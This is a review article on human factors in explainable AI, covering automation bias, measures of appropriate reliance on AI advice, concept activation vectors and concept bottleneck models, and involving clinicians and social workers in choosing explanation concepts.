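# Human factors in explainable AI: stakeholder-designed concepts, mental models and automation bias

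## Background: AI advice, explanations and appropriate reliance

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. Human-factors research in XAI studies how people interpret these explanations and whether the explanations improve their decisions. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the need for explanations to MYCIN, a 1970s medical AI system with a large explanation component, and the term XAI to a much later project at DARPA, the US military's research agency. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) describes an XAI system as one that explains the reasoning behind its decisions and predictions. Existing methods vary widely in how well they do this.

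Much of the research concerns AI decision support, in which an AI system gives advice on a case and a person makes the decision. For example, a doctor in an emergency department may read a chest X-ray with the AI's suggestion, "pneumonia, right lung", shown beside it and perhaps a coloured patch over part of the lung. The doctor can accept or overrule the suggestion, and signs the report either way.

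Deep learning performs as well as medical experts or better on some narrow image-reading tasks, such as finding dividing cells on a tissue slide. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), a study of pathology experts working with AI, identifies two obstacles to letting software report diagnoses without a doctor: a wrong diagnosis can injure a patient, and the law has not settled who is liable when a machine makes the mistake. Medical professionals therefore still make the final decision and are responsible for it.

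Lending and hiring have similar arrangements. Researchers and policymakers have often called for a "human in the loop" there, meaning a person who can override the system. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, cite the usual rationale, that this person is the "last line of defense against AI failures". This assumes that the person recognises failures, but Schoeffer and colleagues note that people often follow wrong advice and override right advice. An explanation should help them tell right advice from wrong.

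### Kinds of explanation

The simplest addition to an AI suggestion is a confidence score, such as "pneumonia, 87%". It gives the strength of the prediction but no reason for it, so it is not strictly an explanation, though experimenters test it alongside explanations. Feature weights list the inputs, such as age, temperature and white-cell count, with a number for how far each one pushed the output up or down. SHAP is a widely used method for computing them. For images, a heatmap colours the parts that most influenced the output. It shows where the influence came from but not what in that area caused it. For example, a red patch over the lower lung might reflect fluid, the edge of a rib or a change in contrast.

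Other explanations are closer to the way doctors talk. The system can show earlier X-rays that the model treats as similar to the present one, along with their confirmed diagnoses, and leave the comparison to the doctor. A concept-based explanation lists the concepts the model detected or used, where a concept is a property that a person can name and look for, such as "irregular border" in a skin lesion. Concept bottleneck models compute their answer from a list of such concepts. A language model can also write an explanation in ordinary prose, which may mention anything a colleague would and reads fluently whether or not it matches what the system did. Martens and colleagues discuss counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the result. For example, a bank's system would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had exceeded $3,000.

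An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if it convinces its reader. Any of these explanations can be one without the other. Martens and colleagues give an example from credit scoring in which the explanation cites the applicant's employment stability, although the model doesn't use it. Few applicants would suspect anything, because lenders do care about steady jobs. Other explanations are faithful but implausible. If a chest X-ray model had learned to react to a metal marker that one hospital's technicians place in the corner of the film, a faithful heatmap would highlight the marker. The doctor would find this absurd, but would learn something important about the system.

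The gap is possible because many explanation methods are separate programs that developers run on a finished model to estimate what influenced its output. Martens and colleagues point out that the approximate version of SHAP can return different sets of important features when run twice with different random seeds. Many people also misread faithful explanations. A faithful explanation answers only "Why did the system deny me credit?", but they take it as an answer to a separate question, "Why am I not creditworthy?"

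Readers can quickly judge whether an explanation is plausible but usually cannot check whether it is faithful, which matters most when the advice is wrong. Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing but badly chosen explanation can combine with automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Readers may then miss an error because the explanation fits their mental model, their working picture of how the system behaves.

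### Appropriate reliance

The aim in designing AI advice should be appropriate reliance, which means that people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue that trying to get people to accept more advice, as researchers did for a long time, makes little sense when the advice is imperfect. Someone who accepts all of it accepts the mistakes too, and can never do better than the AI alone.

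Schemmer and colleagues measure these with a procedure borrowed from research on human advisers. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. The first answer is needed to distinguish a doctor whom the AI misled from one who would have made the same mistake unaided. The table below applies the procedure to an invented example in which a doctor checks 100 X-rays for pneumonia with an AI that is right on 80 of them.

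| | AI advice right (80 cases) | AI advice wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right (79 cases) | 64 cases: doctor and AI agree, and the answer stays right | 15 cases: the doctor keeps the right answer in 12 and switches to the wrong one in 3 |
| First answer wrong (21 cases) | 16 cases: the doctor switches to the right answer in 8 and keeps the wrong one in 8 | 5 cases: doctor and AI agree, and the answer stays wrong |

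Two of the four cells show a disagreement, and each yields a measure. The doctor corrected 8 of the 16 wrong first answers for which the advice was right, or 50%. Schemmer and colleagues call this share relative AI reliance. The doctor kept 12 of the 15 correct first answers for which the advice was wrong, or 80%, and this share is relative self-reliance. The other 3 cases are negative consultations, in which a person changes a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice.

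Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the doctor and the AI initially agree from both measures. If the doctor keeps the shared answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own reading. If the doctor changes it, it is doubtful that "reliance" describes what happened.

Authors use "over-reliance" for different counts. The invented doctor ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 8 of the 20 wrong-advice cases, but in 5 of those the doctor was wrong from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reserves the term for the other 3, the negative consultations. The difference can be very large in real data. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and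 the final diagnosis matched it in 93 of those 120 (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the unassisted diagnosis was also wrong, and only 12 went from right to wrong. Over the whole trial, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right with the AI and 32 lost accuracy. The 81 cases still matter, because the AI's output supported a mistake that better advice might have corrected, but they are a different problem from a doctor giving up a correct diagnosis because of the AI.

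Studies also use different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. They report a negative consultation rate of about 7% of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. The invented doctor above has a rate of 3% by this method, but 20% if we count only the cases where a negative consultation was possible.

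Most studies use the answer-first procedure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 published studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used two or more steps. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions involve no separate first answer, since the advice is on the screen from the start, and that people who have already guessed may stick to their guess. One way to avoid this problem is to compare people who receive advice with people who don't. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of rulings that courts make when a defendant fails to respond, measured over-reliance by counting the cases in which assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation while unassisted reviewers got the same point right. There were few such cases for each legal requirement, and the gains from correct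 advice outweighed them. However, this comparison cannot show what any particular assisted reviewer would have answered alone.

A deeper objection to the definition is that people often learn only afterwards, if ever, whether advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues concede that if an AI's errors are random, with no detectable pattern, the best policy is to always follow it when it is more accurate than the person on average, and never when it is less accurate. A doctor who follows that policy will sometimes act on wrong advice, and the table will count that sensible decision as a failure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) develops the point by separating two tasks that the usual definition combines: forming a correct belief about how often the AI is right, and using evidence from the present case to decide whether to follow it this time. If a doctor thinks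 the system is right 70% of the time when the true figure is 95%, the system's test results may be all the doctor needs. A doctor who knows the true figure but still cannot tell when the system is wrong needs better evidence about each case, which an explanation might help provide.

### The accuracy of person and AI together

Appropriate reliance matters because of what it does to the final decisions, and the link is simple arithmetic. Schoeffer and colleagues write final accuracy, for yes-or-no decisions, as the share of cases in which the person correctly follows the AI plus the share in which the person correctly overrides it. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *p* the share of AI-right cases that the person decides correctly, and *q* the share of AI-wrong cases that the person decides correctly. Then

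team accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·q.

For the doctor in the table, *a* is 0.8. The final answer is right in 64 + 8 = 72 of the 80 cases with right advice, so *p* is 0.9, and in 12 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, so *q* is 0.6. The team's accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, or 84%, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 79% for the doctor alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, and it is the usual argument for having both a person and a machine.

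The result is easy to lose. By rejecting a tenth of the right advice, the doctor gives away 8 cases in 100, and has to win back more than 8 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. With *a* and *p* as they are, the team therefore beats the AI alone only if *q* exceeds 0.4. In general the condition is

q > a(1 − p)/(1 − a),

and it becomes harsher as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor still rejects a tenth of its right advice, the team cannot match the AI even if the doctor catches every single error: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 1 comes to 0.905. To have any chance of adding something, the doctor would have to accept about 95% of the right advice. With a very accurate system, then, needless overruling can cost more than blind acceptance, at least while all errors count the same. A missed tumour and a false alarm do not, and the formula has no term for the difference.

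In tasks with more than two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice must still find the right answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes two hypothetical users, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with the help of an AI. The AI's explanations let both users tell without error when its advice is right. By the usual definition, both rely on it almost flawlessly, yet Avery's expected team accuracy is 82% and Blake's is 55%. Both follow all the right advice, so the whole gap must come from the answers they substitute for the wrong advice.

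### Trust, agreement and accuracy as substitutes

Many studies report measures that are easier to collect than these shares. The most tempting is trust, which takes only a questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, the attitude of being willing to make oneself vulnerable to another party, from reliance, the behaviour of acting on that party's advice. People sometimes do one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but follows the advice because it seems the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general and reject a particular recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. Raees and Papangelis add that people can express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them, which is no evidence that they would notice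 its mistakes.

Agreement with the AI is at least a measure of behaviour. Eight of the 22 studies in their review measured how often the final answer matched the AI's, and eight measured how often people switched to the AI's answer after seeing it. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the same agreement rate can accompany very different levels of accuracy. If an AI is right in two thirds of cases and a person follows it in two thirds of cases, the agreement rate is 66.7%. The team is right every time if the person rejects exactly the wrong advice, but only a third of the time if the person rejects only right advice.

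Overall accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies reported, is a better measure, since the purpose is to make right decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* recommends it over outcome-based measures of appropriate reliance, partly because those measures can credit a person for rejecting a wrong answer in favour of another wrong answer. That seems fair for judging a finished team, but accuracy is much weaker evidence of what an explanation did to its readers. The doctor from the table reaches 84% accuracy, and so does a colleague who accepts all the right advice but catches only 4 of the 20 errors. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60%, perhaps because the hospital had bought a new scanner, and both doctors kept accepting right advice and catching errors at the same rates, the first doctor's team would drop to 78% and the colleague's to 68%.

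Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that an explanation can raise accuracy in an experiment merely by making people follow the AI more often. For example, suppose doctors with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.6 work with an AI that is right 80% of the time. Together they reach 76% accuracy. If an explanation persuades the doctors to accept every suggestion, accuracy rises to 80%. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy would report that the explanation helped, even though the doctors no longer caught any of the AI's errors.

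## Concepts as the terms of an explanation

An explanation can help a doctor notice a wrong AI suggestion only if the doctor can check the explanation against the case. This is hard with a heatmap, which doesn't name a finding, and easier with a concept such as "enlarged heart", which the doctor can look for on the same X-ray. If the heart is a normal size, the doctor has found a mistake in the explanation and has a reason to doubt the suggestion.

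### What counts as a concept

Researchers often use "concept" to mean more than a property that a person can name and look for. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition that includes "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea", and sorts what researchers call concepts into four types. Symbolic concepts are attributes that people define, such as a beak, and textual concepts are pieces of a written description, such as "a bird with bright feathers". Prototypes are training examples, or parts of them, that show a typical trait. Unsupervised concept bases are clusters of similar samples that a network has formed by itself. A prototype or cluster meets the narrower definition only once somebody can say what to look for in it.

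An input feature is any value the model receives. A knee X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels arrives as 262,144 brightness values, none of which means anything to a radiologist on its own. Some database columns are also concepts. "Age" is both an input feature and a concept because a doctor can name it and check it, but a ratio that an engineer computed from four other columns is probably only an input feature. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that people want to know whether the "glass" concept or the "paper" concept mattered more, and that they can't learn this from scores for individual pixels.

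A class label is the answer the system has to give. For a system that looks for pneumonia, "pneumonia" is the label and "consolidation" (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air) is a concept. The distinction depends on the task, because "consolidation" would be the label for a system built to find it. A concept is useful in an explanation only if the reader can tell whether it is present without first deciding the answer.

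Networks also contain directions that nobody has named. A network turns each image into a long list of numbers, called activations, and a direction is a particular combination of those numbers. Some directions track a regular pattern in the images, but until somebody identifies the pattern, a doctor who is told that direction 212 was high won't know what to look for.

Some cases only partly fit the definition. Doctors say that a patient "looks unwell" and act on it, so the property has a name. But it is harder to look for, because it depends on colour, posture, breathing and much else, and two doctors may disagree. A developer could ask several doctors to rate the same patients separately and use the concept only if they mostly agree. Even then, it would be a poor concept for a system that predicts which patients will get worse, because judging that a patient looks unwell is already part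 of making that prediction.

"Time pressure" in an email raises a similar problem. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used it as one of six concepts in a model that detects fraudulent emails. They regard such concepts as partly subjective, and contrast them with visual ones like "striped chest" in a model that identifies sparrows. Readers can disagree about whether "Please reply by Friday" is pressure or a routine office request. A rule that the email must state both a deadline and a penalty, for instance, would make the concept easier to check but would miss subtler pressure.

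Experts also use patterns that they cannot put into words. A pathologist might sort slides reliably by such a pattern, but it is not yet a concept, because it has no name and nobody else can look for it. If the pathologist collects examples, colleagues who study them may learn to find the pattern and agree on a name. An explanation that uses this name would then work for those colleagues but not for a patient or a newly qualified doctor.

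### Concept activation vectors

Examples are also enough for a computer to search for a concept inside a trained model. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that estimates how sensitive a model is to a concept that its developers never gave it. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst tests whether stripes affect a network's recognition of zebras by taking the following steps.

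1. The analyst collects pictures of striped things, and random pictures for comparison.
2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations at one chosen layer. Each picture is now a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units.
3. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary between the two sets of points. The vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector, *v*.
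4. For each zebra photograph *x*, the analyst computes how the network's "zebra" score would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along *v*. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) stands for the activations and *h* for the rest of the network, from that layer to the score.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

If the "zebra" score rises in 90 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The size of each rise doesn't affect the TCAV score. A concept that raises the output slightly in every photograph gets a score of 1, while one that raises it greatly in half of them and lowers it in the rest gets 0.5.

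Any set of pictures yields a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In the zebra network, this test removed "dotted", which had scored high at one layer.

The method needs few examples. Thirty pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that "arms" mattered to a network's recognition of dumbbells. But the vector captures whatever the examples share, which may include more than the analyst intended. When Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. The vector seems to have been partly about clothes, and a reader told only that "CEO" mattered to an output would not know this.

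"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also compared TCAV with heatmaps on networks whose behaviour could be checked. The researchers wrote captions into the training pictures, then tested each network on pictures without captions to see how far it had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched this measured reliance. Fifty online workers saw heatmaps instead and had to identify whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This is good evidence against those heatmaps, but weaker evidence for TCAV as an explanation, because no participants had to interpret its scores.

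Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For the most severe grade, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, they were also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at grade 1. TCAV cannot do this because it only describes an existing model. Its score also covers a whole class of images, so a doctor cannot use it to learn why the model gave a particular image its grade.

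### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the concepts part of the computation. A concept encoder *g* takes the input *x* and produces a score for each concept on a fixed list. A task predictor *f* receives those scores and nothing else, and computes the answer:

y = f(g(x)).

One such model graded osteoarthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, which described bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

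Suppose a model for pneumonia uses three concepts: consolidation, air bronchogram (air-filled airways that show up as dark branches against white lung) and enlarged heart. An enlarged heart counts against pneumonia here because heart failure can also fill the lungs with fluid. Each concept is 1 if the model detects it and 0 if not, and the task predictor is a weighted sum:

log-odds = −1 + 2(consolidation) + 1.5(air bronchogram) − 2(enlarged heart).

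Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. Log-odds of *z* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z), so zero means 50%. If the model detects consolidation and an enlarged heart, the log-odds are −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, and the probability of pneumonia is 27%. If the doctor then looks at the film, judges the heart normal and removes "enlarged heart", the log-odds become −1 + 2 = 1, and the probability rises to 73%.

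This correction is a concept intervention, which also lets the doctor see what the model would have predicted if a sign had been absent. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value in the model, not the thing that value represents. The rise from 27% to 73% shows how the model uses "enlarged heart", but not what would happen to a patient whose heart shrank.

To train such a model, developers need examples with labels for the concepts as well as the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

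- In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts and *f* learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The developer connects the two parts afterwards.
- In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the scores that *g* produces, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A large λ keeps the scores close to the concept labels. A small λ lets the network bend them towards whatever improves the answer.

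The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the bird photographs, the independent model 24.0% and the sequential model 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. On the knee X-rays, all three did at least as well as the ordinary network. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, while a linear classifier applied to the finished ordinary network to recover the concepts, much as in TCAV, got about 9% wrong.

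Interventions worked best with independent training, because the task predictor had learned from true concept labels, which are what a correction supplies. On the knee X-rays, correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But a joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, because its concept scores no longer matched the named concepts well. All these corrections came from labels in the datasets, so they show what perfect corrections would achieve. User experiments are needed to test whether people make good corrections at work.

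### Wrong detections and unchecked labels

A bottleneck ensures that the answer came from the concept scores, but not that each score means what its name suggests. The most obvious failure is a wrong detection, like the enlarged heart above, which is also the easiest for a reader to catch if they check.

Errors in the training labels are harder to see. In the bird dataset, each concept label came from a single online worker with no expertise in birds, and some workers called a belly "rufous" where others called it "red". Koh and colleagues reduced these errors by taking a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". This removed much of the noise, but it also labelled parts that some photographs do not show, and it ignored differences between the sexes and between young and adult birds.

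Labels of this kind also let a network recognise the species first and then output that species' usual traits. The reader would see "crow, because the wings are black" when the model had in effect inferred the black wings from the species. High concept accuracy would not rule this out if the test labels came from the same vote.

The knee dataset has a similar problem. Radiologists recorded most of the signs only for participants who had at least one knee graded 2 or higher on the original scale at some visit. For everyone else, the researchers who prepared the data entered zero. "No bone spur" can therefore mean either that a radiologist looked and found none or that nobody looked because the diagnosis seemed to make it unnecessary.

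Labelling by hand is expensive, so many developers now obtain concepts from foundation models, which are large pretrained models that can be adapted to many tasks. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a language model may write the list of concepts. A vision-language model, which has learned to match pictures with text, then converts each image and each concept into a vector, and the product of the two vectors is the concept score. Nobody has to check whether the concept is in the image. The method also produces scores for concepts that no photograph can show, such as the taste of a food. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) points out that language models often include such concepts in their lists.

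Panousis and Marcos compared the concepts that such models used with human labels. The models often reached high accuracy by relying on concepts that helped separate the classes but were wrong for the image. A common measure, overall agreement with the human labels, can hide these errors. If 10 of 100 concepts are present in an image, a model that detects none of them still agrees with the labels on 90. Panousis and Marcos therefore use precision, the share of detected concepts that are present. Their Clarity score combines precision with task accuracy and with how few concepts the model uses for each image.

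Gong and colleagues try to get a better list of concepts by extracting recurring directions from the image model's own activations. For each direction, a multimodal language model describes the images that activate the direction most strongly. A language model then condenses the descriptions into candidate names and discards those that seem invisible or irrelevant. The final classifier uses only the part of each image's representation that the chosen concepts can reconstruct. Over eleven image tasks, it averaged 86.97% accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a classifier that used the full representation.

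This makes it more likely that the image model can distinguish the concepts on the list. But each name is still a language model's guess at what a handful of images share, so the names have the same problem as the "CEO" vector. Before showing the names to a doctor as reasons, a developer would need people to check them against new images.

### Leakage and incomplete lists

Concept scores can also mislead when every detection is correct. Suppose the pneumonia model uses scores between 0 and 1, and the screen shows a concept as detected whenever its score exceeds 0.5. When a film shows consolidation, the network has learned to score it 0.95 if a certain hospital's metal marker is in the corner and 0.55 if the marker is absent, because that hospital treats many pneumonia patients. With no other concept present, the model's predicted probability of pneumonia is 71% with the marker and 52% without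 it. The doctor sees "consolidation detected" in both cases, which is true. The explanation is plausible but not faithful, because it leaves out the marker.

Researchers call this leakage: a concept score carries information that does not belong to the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms by means of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the answer. Task leakage occurs when

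I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

so that the representation reveals more about the answer than the concept itself does. Inter-concept leakage is the same excess with another concept in place of Y, as when the score for consolidation also reveals the size of the heart.

Leakage is most likely when the list of concepts is incomplete, meaning that the input contains information about the answer that the concepts do not. Real lists are usually incomplete. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the knee signs, including those for cysts, because they were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays and made the predictions worse. If a patient's X-ray shows a cyst, the explanation cannot mention it. Choosing better concepts, with the help of the people who will use the advice, can reduce the problem, but a network trained to be accurate will tend to pass missing information through any channel it has.

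Most researchers in this area have treated leakage as a defect to remove. They argue that correcting a concept may also overwrite the hidden information, with unpredictable effects, and that readers can no longer reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, since a model without it can't be accurate enough for anyone to want to use. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the extra information makes up for what the list lacks. Localisation means that the model's information about each concept is in the component that a correction changes, so that the correction works as intended.

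The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model restricted to these concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A second model, which had 500 additional unlabelled units and was trained with a penalty for errors that remained after all 22 concepts had been set to their true values, identified 73.3%. It detected the 22 concepts about as well as the restricted model and responded better to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a given species were the same in both models.

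These results are good evidence that leaky models can be accurate and still respond to corrections, but they are less reassuring about explanations. Having five large weights in common does not show how much 500 small ones add up to, and most of the gain of 26 percentage points presumably came from units the reader never sees. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions anyway. That seems too strong, because if the task predictor is a simple sum of yes-or-no concepts, the reader can recompute the answer exactly, even when the answer is poor. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the worry that leakage helps models learn shortcuts like the metal marker, because all deep networks have this weakness. But an ordinary network does not also show the doctor a list of plausible medical reasons for its prediction.

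Later work has also weakened the claim about corrections. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that correcting concepts can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds. Correcting a concept leaves the hidden units unchanged, and the task predictor may handle the resulting combination badly.

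Correcting only some of the errors can do harm even without hidden units. In the earlier example, the pneumonia model detected consolidation and an enlarged heart on a film and gave a probability of 27%. If both detections were wrong and the patient is healthy, the two errors cancelled out. A doctor who removes only "enlarged heart" makes a valid correction but raises the probability of pneumonia to 73%. It returns to 27% only when the doctor also removes "consolidation".

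Verghese and colleagues measured how often this happens with 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They used models with additional unlabelled units and the training penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends. Correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the sequences the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a second penalty, for corrections that make the answer worse, reduced this share to 51.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. The increases in error were mostly small, and a sequence counted as harmful even if only one intermediate step was worse than the start. Still, a busy doctor is likely to correct one or two concepts and stop, which leaves the model in one of these intermediate states.

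## Why the people who decide should help choose the concepts

Somebody has to decide which concepts an explanation can mention. Developers often write the list themselves or take it from a dataset. The argument for involving the people who will use the advice goes as follows:

1. An explanation exposes an error only if its reader can check its terms against the case.
2. Which terms a reader can check depends on their training, the information in front of them and the actions open to them.
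3. Developers cannot reliably guess these things.
4. Developers should therefore choose the terms together with the people who will read them.

The claim that readers must be able to check an explanation rests mostly on reasoning. A doctor who can't recognise consolidation has to take "pneumonia, because of consolidation" on trust. Checking may show that a term is false of the case or irrelevant to the answer, like the metal marker that the heatmap highlights. A busy doctor who is able to check a term may still not do so, and only experiments on users' decisions can show how often doctors check.

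### What different readers can check

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) draw on five projects in which they worked with users who had no training in machine learning. Most of the models used tables of data, so the explanations listed input features, which served the same purpose as concepts in explanations of image models. Users in different jobs wanted explanations in very different terms.

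One model flagged computers that might be infected with malware, using features such as the number of failed look-ups and the randomness of the web addresses a computer had tried to reach. The security analysts found the raw logs more useful than these features, because their next step was to investigate the specific addresses. In another project, six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years' experience used predictions of complications after heart surgery. They were used to seeing a patient's full record over time, and often found the pulse signal itself more useful than the average pulse. Experts who monitored satellites needed to know which readings were real and which the software had filled in.

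Other users wanted less detail. People who ran online courses preferred broad terms such as "participation", which combines measures like hours of video watched and homework attempted. Child-welfare workers had too many separate items to read, and Zytek and colleagues suggest giving them a single total of referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse.

This is direct evidence that different users ask for different terms, often because of what they can see and do. An analyst, for example, can investigate an address but can't do much with a randomness score. But the evidence comes from the researchers' accounts of their own projects, and it doesn't show that users catch more of a model's errors when they get the terms they prefer.

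Different kinds of people can also read the same case. Zytek and colleagues distinguish the people who make decisions from those affected by the decisions, who often know little about machine learning or the field. But a parent might know that an old referral was about a different family, which a social worker could not tell from the file.

### Child-welfare screening

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the child-welfare project in detail. For a year, the researchers worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who screen reports of possible child abuse and decide which to investigate. A team of screeners spends five to ten minutes on each case. A model with 461 features scores the case from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years.

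The features already met the usual standard for being interpretable, since people had selected them by hand and described them in English. They still caused most of the screeners' confusion and distrust. An explanation might contain the line "child has siblings: False", when screeners wanted "child does not have siblings". The model also had one feature for the child's age and others for age bands, so an explanation could show that being an infant mattered a great deal and that age hardly mattered. The developers combined these features into one line and added up their contributions. They also replaced "positive" and "negative" contributions with "risk factors" and "protective factors", terms the screeners already used, because a positive contribution meant that the child was at greater risk.

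Better wording could not fix every problem. One screener noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered the risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective". The screener could check that the dates were missing, but could not tell why that would lower the score. The effect may have reflected how the county kept its records.

The developers also misjudged which displays would help. They designed five, including one that showed similar past cases. The screeners objected that basing decisions on similar-looking cases can lead to bias, and the developers left this display out of the user study. In that study, 13 screeners analysed 73 cases between them. They rated the list of factors for the case as helpful in 91.8% of the analyses, but rated a display for trying out changes to those factors as helpful in only 16.4%. They never chose the display that ranked the factors by general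 importance.

This supports the claim that developers cannot reliably guess what users need, but they could have discovered some of their wrong guesses without screeners. Twelve data and social scientists with no screening experience tried the same displays. They rated the list of factors as helpful in 90.7% of their analyses, and the display for trying out changes as helpful in 22.6%. An ordinary usability test would have given the developers much the same ranking. The objection to past cases is better evidence for involving screeners, because it depended on knowing how screeners are supposed to make decisions. The study used synthetic data with no real outcomes, so Zytek and colleagues could not measure whether any of the changes led to better decisions.

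### Concepts chosen by a radiologist

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) applied the idea to chest X-rays in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*. Their system, XpertXAI, is a concept bottleneck model with six possible labels: healthy, lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), pleural effusion (fluid in the same space) and cardiomegaly.

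A consultant radiologist read a random sample of reports for each label, highlighted the phrases that matter for diagnosis, and grouped phrases with similar meanings. This took about 20 minutes and produced 17 concepts. The five for lung cancer are mass, nodule, adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), irregular parenchyma (lung tissue) and irregular hilum (the area where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung). A program then labelled the concepts in a dataset of 35,893 X-rays by searching the reports for these phrases, ignoring negative mentions, without further help from the radiologist. The task predictor is a decision tree, and the explanation consists of the two highest-scoring concepts.

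The researchers compared XpertXAI with three kinds of alternative. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM produced heatmaps for an ordinary image classifier. CXR-LLaVA is a multimodal language model that writes X-ray reports. XCBs are bottleneck models that find concepts in radiology reports without an expert.

A radiologist with over ten years' experience scored the explanations for 60 X-rays, 40 of which showed cancer, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Most heatmaps scored 0, and many highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. CXR-LLaVA did fairly well on healthy X-rays but often missed signs of cancer. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on the cancer cases but reported false findings on healthy ones. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy X-ray and on most of the cancer cases. The radiologist's only criticism was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

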